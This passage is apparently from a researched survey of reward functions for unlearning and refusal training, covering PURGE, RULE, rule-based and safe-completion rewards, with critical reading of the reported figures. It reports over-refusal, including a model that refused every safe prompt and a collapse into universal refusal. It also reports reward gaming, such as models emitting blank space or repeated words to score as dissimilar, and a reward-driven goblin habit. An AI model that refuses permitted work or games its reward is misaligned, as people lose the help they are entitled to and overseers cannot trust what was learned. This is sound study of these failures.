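Text that departed further from the original was usually less fluent. The perplexity penalty even made the largest model less fluent. This happened because the reward weighted dissimilarity and perplexity equally, although dissimilarity can vary by tens of points and perplexity moved by only a few. A nine-point gain in dissimilarity therefore easily outweighed a 2.5-point rise in perplexity.

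The 1.3-billion-parameter model scores 34.2 on the combined formula when trained on word overlap alone, but 24.6 when trained on the combined reward. The smallest model shows the same pattern. Training evidently didn't find the best policy for the combined reward, so the rewards alone can't explain the differences between columns.

The test extracts were new to the training process, so the models had learned a general habit of swapping names and numbers or replacing whole phrases, rather than just avoiding 13,500 particular passages. Kassem wanted this behaviour, so that a model that had memorised Alice's address would say "12 Red Street" instead. But this answer invents a false address for a real person, and it earns a higher reward than silence only because it keeps the prose fluent. The extracts also included code, copyright notices and links, which stop working or mislead the reader when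 a model changes a few characters.

The right measure of distance depends on why the passage must be removed. For a page of *Harry Potter*, a close paraphrase solves most of the problem, so counting shared words makes sense. For an address, "number 187, on the street named after Bob" shares few words with the original, but a stalker could still use it to find the house. BERTScore might catch that, but it would also penalise a harmless summary of the *Harry Potter* page for having the same meaning. In Kassem's experiments, the models also learned to output blank space and repeated words, which are very dissimilar to any real text. He relied partly on the KL penalty to prevent this.

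Other researchers have prevented recitation without a reward. Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Obliviate*, change the model's probabilities for selected tokens in a memorised passage, so that it can no longer reproduce the passage exactly but retains information about its subject. As with repetition, knowing the exact tokens makes a more direct method possible. Some details are harder to remove than others. *Proactive Privacy Amnesia for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its method eliminated the exposure of phone numbers in tests, but reduced the exposure of physical addresses by between 9.8 and 87.6 percent.

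### Rules added to a helpfulness reward

Commercial chatbots need finer distinctions than "toxic" or "copied". For example, a request to classify a hateful sentence is acceptable, but a request to write one isn't. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes classifiers in which GPT-4 itself judges an answer against a written rubric. The rubric might sort answers into four kinds: a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in a poor style, disallowed content, and a safe answer. The classifiers rewarded GPT-4 for refusing harmful prompts and for not refusing prompts known to be safe. This reward was used in addition to an ordinary RLHF reward.

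OpenAI reports that GPT-4 answered requests for disallowed content 82 percent less often than GPT-3.5 and produced toxic text in 0.73 percent of cases on a standard test, versus GPT-3.5's 6.48 percent. These figures reflect the change of model and all of GPT-4's safety measures, so they don't isolate the rubric's effect.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, give the construction in full and compare it with human ratings. They break a policy down into propositions, simple statements about an answer that are true or false, such as "contains a short apology", "uses judgmental language" or "complies with the request". A judge model gives the probability that each one is true. The total reward is

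$$R_{\mathrm{tot}}(x,y)=R_{\mathrm{rm}}(x,y)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here $R_{\mathrm{rm}}$ is an RLHF reward for helpfulness, learned from data with no unsafe requests. Each $\phi_i$ is a probability computed from the judge's verdicts, and $w_i$ is its weight. The scheme thus combines RLHF with a judge.

To find the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a prompt that calls for refusal, these were a good refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the forbidden content. They then fitted the weights so that every better answer would score at least 1 point higher than every worse one. Suppose the helpfulness model gives forbidden instructions 2.0 and a polite refusal 1.5. The rules must then score the refusal at least 1.5 points higher than the instructions to put it 1 point ahead overall. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because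 there are only about 20 weights for each kind of response. To tune the judge's instructions, they used only 518 answers labelled by people.

The experiment compared three large models: one trained only for helpfulness, one trained with extra human ratings of safety, and one trained with the rules. Researchers who knew the policy checked each model's answers to 353 prompts without knowing which model wrote each one. Because only 70 of those prompts called for a refusal, the table also includes an automated test on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

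| Training | No disallowed content, human check | Safe prompts answered, human check | No disallowed content, WildChat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| Human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The rules removed most of the disallowed content while adding almost no refusals. On WildChat, though, leakage was 4 percent with the rules and 0.2 percent with the human ratings. Two detectors not used in the reward gave similar results. General ability changed little. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were 75.9, 75.6 and 74.4 percent, with standard errors of nearly one point.

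The human-rated model in the table was a second attempt. The first attempt got a perfect safety score but refused every safe prompt in the test. Mu and colleagues traced this to the raters' examples. For safe prompts, only a third of the data included a refusal ranked as bad, so the reward model had hardly any evidence that refusing could be wrong, and it scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Safety examples made up just 1 percent of the reward model's data, but this was enough to cause the failure. They fixed it by adding a refusal as a bad example for every safe prompt. A rule-based judge penalises a needless refusal as soon as the policy produces one.

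This depends on a competent judge. The smallest judge classified only 44 percent of the propositions correctly, against 94 percent for the largest. With weaker judges, the trained models stayed about as safe but refused more harmless requests. Dropping the helpfulness reward on safety prompts also led to slightly more refusals, so the human preferences in $R_{\mathrm{rm}}$ helped preserve the model's other behaviour.

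### Scoring what an answer gives away

All of these laboratory rewards depend on sorting prompts into those that deserve an answer and those that don't. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* how easily this sorting can go wrong. They asked o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse, for the battery, current and wiring needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It answered fully when the question was phrased as a technical exercise, but refused outright when the wording was slightly more suspicious.

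Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, rewards the content of the answer rather than the decision to refuse. Judge models give each answer a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r=h\cdot s$$

A severe violation of the content policy gets an $s$ of 0, and a minor one something in between. An answer can earn a high $h$ by doing what the user asked or by explaining why it can't and offering a useful alternative. With invented scores, four answers to the pyrotechnics question might compare as follows:

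| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full wiring instructions | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that." | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Refusal that points to safety standards and the manufacturer's data | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Overview with a few borderline details | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

In a sum like the one Mu and colleagues use, an answer's helpfulness could in principle outweigh its safety penalty. A product prevents this when the safety score is 0, because the reward is then 0 however helpful the answer is. The product's weakness, shown in the last row, is that a minor violation can raise the reward if it makes the answer useful enough. The reward also changes the relative probabilities of harmless answers by design, whereas the ideal removal reward would leave them unchanged.

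Before the reinforcement learning, a supervised stage teaches the model three kinds of response: a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal with alternatives. Under this scheme, the model must still refuse when a user states an intention to do harm. Otherwise, it can discuss the general subject as long as it leaves out practical help with wrongdoing.

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in the safety method, then tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The new method made answers safer on ambiguous prompts and left safety about the same on clearly benign or malicious ones. Among safe answers to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4, partly because the scale gives a flat refusal the lowest score. The new model did slightly worse on malicious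 prompts about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures are mostly minor, and a reward that tolerates borderline detail would tend to produce such failures.

Outside reviewers judged answers to 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90 percent of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87 percent of the old version's, and the share they called clearly unsafe fell by a third. They found the new version more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the old one in 30 percent.

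GPT-5 showed larger safety gains over o3, scoring 9 percentage points higher on ambiguous prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. On 620 prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. But the two models also differ in architecture, data and general ability, so the matched pair is better evidence of the reward's effect.

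*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar work on safe answers that explain and offer alternatives, though its own method keeps the refusal and makes it more constructive.

### A habit that came from a reward

A reward can also create the unwanted text. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT began to use goblins and gremlins frequently in its metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, its use of "goblin" rose by 175 percent and of "gremlin" by 52 percent, and the pattern became hard to ignore with GPT-5.4.

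The first clue was that goblin mentions were concentrated in ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language. It accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creatures. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creatures higher. OpenAI doesn't say whether rules, a judge or a model of human preferences computed this reward.

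Training applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. The formula for a single prompt leaves out this side effect of shared parameters. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which answers with the habit were included in later supervised training data and strengthened the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further investigation also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so a filter that removed every example mentioning an animal would have discarded good ones.

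OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured the creatures, and filtered examples containing creature words out of the training data. It did not add a training penalty for the word. GPT-5.5's training had begun before anyone found the cause, so goblins became more common again in that model, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them in Codex, its programming tool, and published a command that lets users switch the instruction off.

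## Can a list of forbidden terms serve as the reward?

A program can recognise abuse or copying from the answer itself and at most one reference text. Facts about a person are harder to recognise. For example, a program can't identify "His first novel was *Carrie*" as forbidden without information about whose first novel it was. PURGE, which Zaradoukas and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, avoids this problem by listing in advance the names, titles and phrases that would reveal the facts. The reward function then only has to search each answer for those terms.

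### From a question to a score

PURGE takes its questions from a set that RWKU released for teaching models to refuse, and it first asks the unmodified model all of them. Suppose the target is Stephen King and one of the questions is "What is the title of Stephen King's first published novel?" The unmodified model answers "Carrie".

Zaradoukas and colleagues then give GPT-4 King's name and the model's answers, and ask for up to 100 names, places, works and concepts that uniquely characterise him, such as book titles, film adaptations, co-authors and pseudonyms. They tell it to leave out generic words like "book" and "author". "Carrie" meets these criteria. They check the candidates by hand and keep the 50 most descriptive.

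The list comes from the model's own answers, so it fits the information that particular model has learned. But it omits any fact missing from those answers, even if a differently worded prompt would bring it out.

Training then samples a group of new answers to each question, eight by default. An answer scores 1 if it avoids every listed term and 0 otherwise, so "Stephen King's first novel was *Carrie*" scores 0, while "*The Sun Also Rises*", a novel by Ernest Hemingway, scores 1. If seven of the eight answers name *Carrie* and one names Hemingway's novel, GRPO gives the wrong answer an advantage of +2.65 and each correct one −0.38. The update makes Hemingway's novel a more likely answer, and the trained model did give that title.

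A multi-word term counts only if all its words appear. In the paper's toy example, the list contains "rich man", and an answer with only "man" scores 1.

### How much Phi-3-Mini forgot

Zaradoukas and colleagues applied PURGE to Phi-3-Mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, and trained a separate copy for each of 20 people. The table gives the average RWKU scores. Lower is better in the first three rows and higher is better in the rest.

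| Test | Original model | After PURGE | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Target: fill-in-the-blank | 0.483 | 0.428 | −0.055 |
| Target: direct questions | 0.523 | 0.422 | −0.101 |
| Target: adversarial prompts | 0.601 | 0.481 | −0.120 |
| Neighbour: fill-in-the-blank | 0.498 | 0.513 | +0.015 |
| Neighbour: direct questions | 0.538 | 0.525 | −0.013 |
| General ability | 0.680 | 0.644 | −0.036 |
| Reasoning | 0.428 | 0.418 | −0.010 |
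| Truthfulness | 0.348 | 0.327 | −0.021 |
| Trivia | 0.383 | 0.423 | +0.040 |

For direct questions, the paper's text gives a fall of 10.07 percent and its table 10.7 percent, but the scores themselves give 10.1 points.

The abstract reports "11% unlearning effectiveness" with 98 percent of utility preserved, but the paper gives no formula for the 11 percent. The three forget scores fell by an average of 9.2 points (17 percent), from 0.536 to 0.444, so 83 percent of the starting score remains. The 98 percent roughly matches the sum of the last four rows, which fell by 1.5 percent. Within that sum, a gain in trivia partly offset a 5 percent loss in general ability.

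Scores also varied from person to person, with standard deviations of around 0.2. With 20 people, each average has an uncertainty of about 0.045, nearly as large as the change in the fill-in-the-blank score. Comparing each person's score before and after training would be more precise, but the paper reports only averages. The evidence for forgetting is stronger on adversarial prompts, where the average fell further and eight of the nine prompt types became less effective.

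RWKU's overlap score gives half marks to some wrong answers, but it can also understate a leak. For example, the trained model called country singer Marie Osmond's debut single "Paper Rosie" instead of "Paper Roses". This answer gets only half marks for recall, although anyone who knows the song would recognise it.

The most misleading case is a question about the pen name of "the mastermind behind 'The Stand'". The original model answered "Richard Bachman", and the trained model answered "Stephen King". The new answer shares no words with the reference, so it scores as perfect forgetting on RWKU. But the question never mentioned King, so the new answer reveals who wrote *The Stand*.

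The membership test adds up the model's average loss on passages about each person, and a higher loss means the passages are less familiar. The total rose only about half a percent, from 40.04 to 40.26. The model could therefore predict text about these people almost as well as before, even though it answered fewer questions about them.

TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, allows an unlearned model to be compared with one that never saw the forgotten data. One of its measures compares the probabilities a model gives to true and false answers. The score was 0.475 before unlearning, 0.484 after PURGE, and 0.627 for the model that never saw the data, so PURGE closed about 6 percent of the gap.

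Zaradoukas and colleagues also tested PURGE on three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. After PURGE, the larger models had higher forget scores. They interpret this as evidence that unwanted facts are harder to remove from larger models. Another possible explanation is that the larger models had learned more before PURGE was applied.

### Giving partial credit

With the binary reward, an answer with one listed term scores the same as an answer with five. If all eight sampled answers contain a listed term, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from them. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2026) keeps the list but replaces the binary score with a graded one.

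They divide a reward into two parts. The information part is what the program extracts from the matches: whether there are any, how many, or which terms matched and how much each matters. The transformation part converts this into a number between 0 and 1. They call a reward verifiable if the program can compute it using only the answer, the list and publicly available resources. A verifiable reward can therefore take many values, although PURGE used only two.

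Their first new reward counts the matches. If listed terms occur $n$ times in an answer $y$, it is

$$r(y)=e^{-n/\tau}$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how lenient the reward is. At $\tau = 0.5$, the best of the six values tested, one match gives a reward of 0.135 and two give 0.018. At $\tau = 5$, one match gives 0.82.

The second reward gives each term a weight based on PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. A language encoder turns every term into a vector that represents its meaning, and the software links terms whose vectors are similar. Imagine someone walking from term to term along these links, preferring the stronger ones. At each step there is a 15 percent chance of jumping back to "Stephen King". Terms where the walker often lands get a high weight $w_j$. An answer then loses the weight of every listed term it contains, and the reward can't fall below zero:

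$$r(y)=\max\Big(0,\;1-\sum_{j\,\in\,y}w_j\Big)$$

To see the difference, suppose a list gives "Carrie" a weight of 0.6, "Brian De Palma" 0.2 and "Maine" 0.1. These weights are invented. Four answers to the question about King's first novel would then score as follows, with $\tau$ at 0.5:

| Answer | Binary | Exponential | PageRank |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| It was *Carrie*, which Brian De Palma filmed. | 0 | 0.018 | 0.2 |
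| I forget the title, but it was set in Maine. | 0 | 0.135 | 0.9 |
| *The Sun Also Rises*. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The one about the telekinetic schoolgirl. | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a group contained only the first two answers, the binary reward would give the model no training signal, but either graded reward would favour the second. The gap between their scores is much larger under PageRank, but this has no effect here because GRPO divides it by the group's standard deviation. The two graded rewards train the model differently only when a group has at least three different scores or the rewards rank its answers differently. For example, PageRank can give different scores to an answer with two central terms and one with two marginal terms, while the exponential reward scores them equally.

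The weights measure closeness in meaning, however, rather than sensitivity. In the basic version, King's own name has a weight of 1, so "I know nothing about Stephen King" gets a reward of zero even though it only repeats a name from the question. A private person's phone number might not resemble any other term on the list, so no link would lead to it and the walker would never reach it. Its weight would then be zero, and revealing it wouldn't lower the model's reward.

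The basic version concentrated the weight on very few terms. On a King list of 61, the top five held 34 percent. Zaradoukas and colleagues got better forgetting by spreading the weight more evenly while keeping the terms in the same order. When they put all the weight on the top term, the fill-in-the-blank score ended at 0.467, compared with 0.346 for the more even version, so covering many terms evidently matters more than singling out the most central one.

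### Did the graded rewards work better?

The new experiment again used Phi-3-Mini and 20 people, with 1,500 training steps. The PageRank row shows the more even version.

| Reward | Target: blanks | Target: questions | Target: adversarial | Neighbour: blanks | Neighbour: questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (original model) | 0.657 | 0.539 | 0.629 | 0.604 | 0.537 |
| Binary | 0.372 | 0.365 | 0.408 | 0.458 | 0.504 |
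| Exponential | 0.379 | 0.382 | 0.417 | 0.474 | 0.495 |
| PageRank | 0.346 | 0.350 | 0.390 | 0.473 | 0.498 |

Zaradoukas and colleagues say that both new rewards consistently outperform the binary one. But by the end of training, the exponential reward was slightly worse than the binary reward on all three forget tests. The PageRank reward was better on all three, although the differences are small compared with the variation between people.

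The claim that training is up to three times faster applies to PageRank. After 500 steps, PageRank had reduced the forget scores by an average of 37.1 percent, a level the binary reward reached only at step 1,500. But PageRank gained only another 3 points over its last 1,000 steps. At that pace, a small difference in forgetting corresponds to a large difference in steps, so the threefold figure depends heavily on which level of forgetting we compare. The early results are more convincing, since PageRank had reduced the scores by 25.2 percent after 100 steps, compared with 13.3 percent for the binary reward.

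The paper's theory for the speed-up doesn't fit the results well. Under this theory, the number of steps needed with the exponential reward grows with $\tau^2$, so a $\tau$ of 0.1 should be 25 times faster than 0.5. In the paper's test, 0.1 gave weak forgetting. The theory also predicts that the exponential reward still provides a useful signal when most answers are already clean. But if none of the eight answers contains a listed term, they all score 1, just as they would with the binary reward.

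The original model's scores may also not be comparable with the trained models'. The fluency figures are totals over people, and the original model's total of 33.8 looks like the sum for five people rather than 20, so the trained models' totals of about 132 don't show a fourfold gain. The original model's membership figures are also about a quarter the size of the others. If its other scores come from fewer people too, the table overstates or understates what training changed.

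This affects the most worrying result in the table, the fall in neighbour knowledge from 0.604 to 0.458 with the binary reward. The same untouched model scored 0.498 on this test in the original PURGE experiment, which would make the loss 0.04 instead of 0.146. The new binary models used nominally the same method and settings as the original PURGE models, but they forgot more (an average forget score of 0.38 compared with 0.44) and scored lower on neighbour blanks (0.458 compared with 0.513).

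Zaradoukas and colleagues attribute the neighbour loss to the training objective because the loss occurs with every reward. But every reward also uses a list of forbidden terms, so the list could equally be the cause.

### What a list misses

The answer about the telekinetic schoolgirl earned the maximum score from all three rewards, although it identifies *Carrie* to anyone who knows the book. Making the reward graded doesn't help when a leak contains no listed term. Zaradoukas and colleagues acknowledge that PURGE doesn't directly catch paraphrases beyond the extracted terms.

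The list can miss aliases and misspellings in the same way. "Paper Rosie" doesn't match "Paper Roses", but the reference is still obvious. A developer could add known variants, but there are too many possible misspellings to include them all.

An answer can also take its meaning from the question. If a user asks "Did Stephen King write as Richard Bachman?", the reply "Yes" confirms the fact without repeating any of it. The reply "B" to a multiple-choice question can do the same. A program would have to check the question and answer together to catch these replies, but PURGE's reward checks only the answer.

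Balbastre and colleagues give a rough idea of how much this matters. They reused PURGE's published lists to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, after a short supervised stage, and had a judge model examine its answers to new questions. For the median person, 35 percent of the answers named the target and 50 percent revealed facts about them. Some of the revealing answers may still have contained listed terms, so we can't blame the list for all of them. These lists also came from Phi-3-Mini's answers, and a fact that only the Qwen model knew would have had no entry. (Their smaller models mostly avoided leaks by refusing to answer.)

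Zaradoukas and colleagues suggest that future rewards could compare meanings instead of words while still using a fixed check. Like BERTScore, such a reward might detect the telekinetic schoolgirl, but it could also penalise harmless text with a similar meaning, such as neighbour knowledge.

### What a list wrongly punishes

Many listed terms have innocent uses. King wrote novels called *It*, *Misery* and *The Stand*. If "It" were on the list and the program ignored capital letters, nearly every answer in English would score 0. The manual check should catch such an obvious mistake, but less common words are harder to judge. An answer containing "Maine" might reveal King's birthplace, or it might be about lobster fishing.

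Leaving a common word off the list also has a drawback, because that word may be the answer the language model should forget. In one RWKU item about the fashion model Cindy Crawford, the correct completion of "Cynthia Ann Crawford … is an American" is "model". GPT-4's instructions exclude generic terms, but if "model" were exempt, the reward would not penalize naming Crawford's profession. The PURGE model completed the sentence with "actress", so either "model" was on the list or the suppression spread beyond the listed terms.

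The list can also forbid the neighbour knowledge that training is supposed to preserve. GPT-4 is instructed to include film adaptations and co-authors, and the King list includes *The Shining*. "Jack Nicholson played Jack Torrance in *The Shining*" would score 0, although under RWKU the model should keep this fact. PURGE trains only on questions about King, so it might never sample that exact sentence. But it penalises the film's title whenever it comes up in an answer about him, and because all prompts share the same parameters, the penalty could also affect answers to other questions.

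The choice of terms seems to matter a great deal. In a separate test, Zaradoukas and colleagues had five other language models extract the terms for King and trained with each list. They conclude that PURGE performs consistently regardless of which model builds the list. The fill-in-the-blank scores suggest otherwise:

| Model that built the list | King (lower is better) | Neighbour (higher is better) |
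|---|---:|---:|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.464 | 0.700 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.464 | 0.667 |
| GPT-5 | 0.339 | 0.567 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.339 | 0.567 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.268 | 0.467 |

The lists that made the model forget more about King also made it lose more neighbour knowledge. The pattern is weaker on direct questions, but DeepSeek R1's list again produced both the most forgetting and the lowest neighbour score. These results cover only one person, and RWKU averages only about 16 fill-in-the-blank questions per target, so one or two answers can change a score noticeably. Even so, the 0.196 gap between the best and worst lists on King is more than three times PURGE's average improvement on this test in the main experiment.

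## How can a reward teach a model which questions to refuse?

PURGE trains only on questions about the person to be forgotten, so its reward never covers the questions the model should still answer. RULE, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, adds such questions to the training and scores answers differently depending on the prompt, so the model has to learn which questions to refuse. For example, it should refuse to give Stephen King's pseudonym but still give J.K. Rowling's.

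### Refusing too much, then learning when to answer

Training starts with a supervised stage. Zhang and colleagues rewrite stock refusals such as "I'm not certain about that" to name the target ("I'm not certain about Stephen King"), then fine-tune the model to give these replies to questions about him. This stage takes about two minutes on four A100 chips. Without it, the model refuses too rarely for a reward to reinforce refusals. But the fine-tuned model also refuses similar questions about other people.

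Reinforcement learning is supposed to correct this. For each target, the forget prompts include 162 questions and 162 fill-in-the-blank sentences. The boundary prompts ask about other famous people in nearly the same words. Training takes 20 steps, or about 28 minutes.

When Jin and colleagues trained a model to refuse questions about a person, it still filled in blanks in sentences about that person. RULE trains on both formats, so a low score on the blanks doesn't show that refusal spread from one format to the other.

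### A reward with two branches

In the formula below, each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise:

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12\,[y\text{ refuses}]+\tfrac12\,[y\text{ names the target}] & \text{if } x \text{ is a forget prompt}\\[4pt]\tfrac12\,[y\text{ doesn't refuse}]+\tfrac12\,[\text{ROUGE-L}(y,y_{\text{orig}})>\tau] & \text{if } x \text{ is a boundary prompt}\end{cases}$$

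Half the reward on a boundary prompt depends on whether the answer's word overlap with the original model's answer, $y_{\text{orig}}$, exceeds a threshold $\tau$. A program detects refusals by searching for phrases such as "don't know" or "not familiar", which makes the reward verifiable.

Suppose the model samples these four answers to the question about King's pseudonym. The last column shows the score from a word list that contains both "Stephen King" and "Richard Bachman".

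| Sampled answer | RULE reward | GRPO advantage | Word-list reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| I'm not familiar with Stephen King. | 1 | +1.41 | 0 |
| I don't know. | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Stephen King wrote as Richard Bachman. | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Richard Bachman. | 0 | −1.41 | 0 |

The third answer reveals the pseudonym but earns as much as "I don't know", because RULE's reward doesn't check for the fact. "I'm not certain, but Stephen King wrote as Richard Bachman" would even earn the full reward. The supervised stage probably helps here by making plain refusals common before training with the reward begins.

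Zhang and colleagues report that their phrase matching agrees with human labels in over 95 percent of sampled cases. But it counts any answer containing "Unfortunately," as a refusal, so a good answer about Rowling could lose half its reward for including that word. The published pattern also misses "I cannot provide an answer to that", although the paper lists it as a refusal the pattern catches.

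### What each reward counts as forgetting

The word list and RULE score the first two answers in the table differently because a word list only requires certain words to be absent, while RULE requires the model to recognise a question about King and decline to answer. Zhang and colleagues deliberately reward the model for using King's name, so that it remains aware of what it is supposed to forget.

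To reliably refuse questions about Stephen King's novels, a model must still connect the novels with him. If someone asks who wrote *The Stand*, "I can't help with questions about Stephen King" gets the full reward under RULE, but it also reveals the answer. RULE therefore isn't designed to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on text about King, since such a model would more likely guess or say that it didn't know who wrote the book.

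Zhang and colleagues criticise other unlearning methods for producing gibberish or evasive replies, partly because these reveal that content has been removed and could help an attacker recover it. But a refusal that names the person also reveals the removal. That may be acceptable to a publisher who wants a book removed, but less so to a private person who wants people to stop asking.

### What Llama 3 forgot and what else it lost

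The table shows RWKU scores for Llama 3 8B, with GRPO as the reinforcement learning method. Lower is better for the target, and higher is better for the rest.

| Test | Original model | After supervised stage | After GRPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Target: fill-in-the-blank | 85.6 | 77.1 | 28.0 |
| Target: direct questions | 70.3 | 43.0 | 16.8 |
| Target: adversarial prompts | 74.7 | 51.2 | 38.3 |
| **Target: average** | 76.9 | 57.1 | 27.7 |
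| Naturalness | 70.6 | 73.4 | 89.1 |
| Neighbour: fill-in-the-blank | 93.1 | 83.2 | 76.2 |
| Neighbour: direct questions | 82.0 | 71.6 | 71.3 |
| **Neighbour: average** | 87.6 | 77.4 | 73.7 |

The average forget score fell by nearly two thirds. It fell least on adversarial prompts, where about half of the original score remained. RWKU's scoring suits RULE because it counts refusals as forgetting.

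Part of the rise in naturalness comes from how it is scored. A judge model rates each answer to a forget prompt for readability, helpfulness and truthfulness, and about four fifths of the gain comes from helpfulness. The judge's instructions give the bottom helpfulness score to "I don't know" and the top score to "I'm not allowed to answer questions about Stephen King," which is the form of refusal that the training reward also favours. The original model also loses helpfulness points when it answers correctly, because a correct answer counts as a leak, so the rise in naturalness partly reflects forgetting, which is already measured separately.

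The judge also makes mistakes. In one published example, it gave full marks for truthfulness to the claim that King's family settled in Durham, New Hampshire, when they settled in Durham, Maine.

Whether the model kept everything else matters more. According to the paper's abstract, RULE maintains general utility, and the general tests mostly support this. Reasoning scores rose from 41.0 to 41.7 and trivia recall from 53.7 to 54.8. But neighbour knowledge, meaning facts close to the target, fell by 13.9 points, or about a sixth. We should count this as a loss of utility, since unlearning is most likely to damage these facts.

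Truthfulness, one of the general scores, also rose from 36.4 to 50.5, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the model learning to admit ignorance. This may be a welcome side effect, but an ideal removal reward would not have changed answers to unrelated questions.

Most of the neighbour loss (10.2 of the 13.9 points) came from the supervised stage, which contained no prompts that the model was supposed to answer. Reinforcement learning didn't recover that loss. It cut the forget score by more than half while leaving the score on neighbour questions almost unchanged, so the boundary prompts may have prevented further damage there. However, the score on neighbour blanks fell by another 7 points.

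How RULE builds its boundary prompts could explain why the lost knowledge didn't return. A question about Rowling's pseudonym teaches the model that it may answer questions about pseudonyms if they aren't about King, but not that it may say who played Jack Torrance in *The Shining*. To protect that kind of fact, a developer would probably need boundary prompts about topics related to King as well as about other authors.

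The choice of algorithm also affects the results. Reinforce++, which compares rewards across a whole batch of prompts instead of within one group, lowered the forget score to 22.6 but also lowered neighbour knowledge to 64.2. The abstract's main figure for forgetting comes from this version and its main figure for naturalness from the GRPO version, so no single model achieved both.

In another experiment, RULE removed knowledge of *Harry Potter* from Llama 2 7B without a comparable loss. The model's score on the books dropped from 63.9 to 0.9, while its utility score rose from 55.2 to 55.6. A results table for Llama 3.1 is less informative because its figures for the original model are identical to those for Llama 3, which looks like a copying error.

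Zhang and colleagues also offer a theorem that RULE makes fewer mistakes than supervised refusal training. The theorem compares upper bounds on the sum of two probabilities, that of answering a forget prompt and that of refusing a permitted one. The bound for supervised training includes a 1 for permitted prompts because the model might refuse all of them. RULE's bound replaces this 1 with a term that shrinks as more answers are sampled during training.

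A lower upper bound doesn't prove that a model makes fewer mistakes, though, and the supervised model in the experiment was far from refusing everything. The theorem also assumes that boundary prompts are representative of all permitted prompts, which the neighbour results give us reason to doubt.

### What happens without the boundary prompts

Zhang and colleagues found the clearest evidence of over-suppression when they replaced the boundary prompts with forget prompts written for another target. The forget score improved from 27.7 to 19.9, so a developer who looked only at that score would have chosen the resulting model. But neighbour retention fell from 73.7 to 23.6, and naturalness from 89.1 to 25.4.

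Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a collapse into universal refusal, but the naturalness score of 25.4 suggests that the replies themselves also deteriorated. That score is the average of three scores out of 100, one of which is readability, so readability was at most about 76. It was 99.6 for the full method, and a model that fluently refused everything should score about as well.

The cause of this collapse is harder to identify because the paper describes the replacement prompts in two ways. In one place it calls them "unrelated rejection targets", and in another it says they concern a person whose information the model is supposed to retain. If the reward favoured answering them, the collapse is puzzling, because they would have worked much like ordinary boundary prompts, which also ask about another famous person. If the reward favoured refusing them, the collapse is unsurprising,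 because the model was never rewarded for answering during training. In that case, the experiment shows that a model needs to be rewarded for answering some questions, but not that those questions have to resemble the forbidden ones.

### Steering a model towards refusal

A later experiment tests more directly how much resemblance matters. *ASRU* (Guang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to models that answer questions about images, mainly Qwen3-VL, a family of such models from Alibaba. The researchers first teach each model the biographies of invented people, each with a portrait, and then try to remove what it learned about 5 percent of them.

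Guang and colleagues replace RULE's supervised stage with activation steering. Activations are the numbers a layer computes as it processes a prompt. They average the activations over questions about the people to be forgotten, then over private questions about computer-generated faces the model has never seen. Subtracting the first average from the second gives a vector $v$ that points roughly from knowing a person to not knowing them. They then adjust a single weight matrix so that a forget prompt that used to produce activations $a$ now produces $a+\lambda v$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength, while the activations for retain prompts stay the same.

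Steering alone has little visible effect. In the smaller Qwen model, even the best settings produced refusals in only 5 to 8 percent of sampled answers. That was enough for GRPO to build on, using this verifiable reward:

| Reward | Forget prompt | Boundary prompt |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Refusal | True answer |
| 0.5 | Slight word overlap with the true answer | High word overlap with the true answer |
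| 0.1 | Anything else | Anything else |
| 0 | True answer | Refusal |

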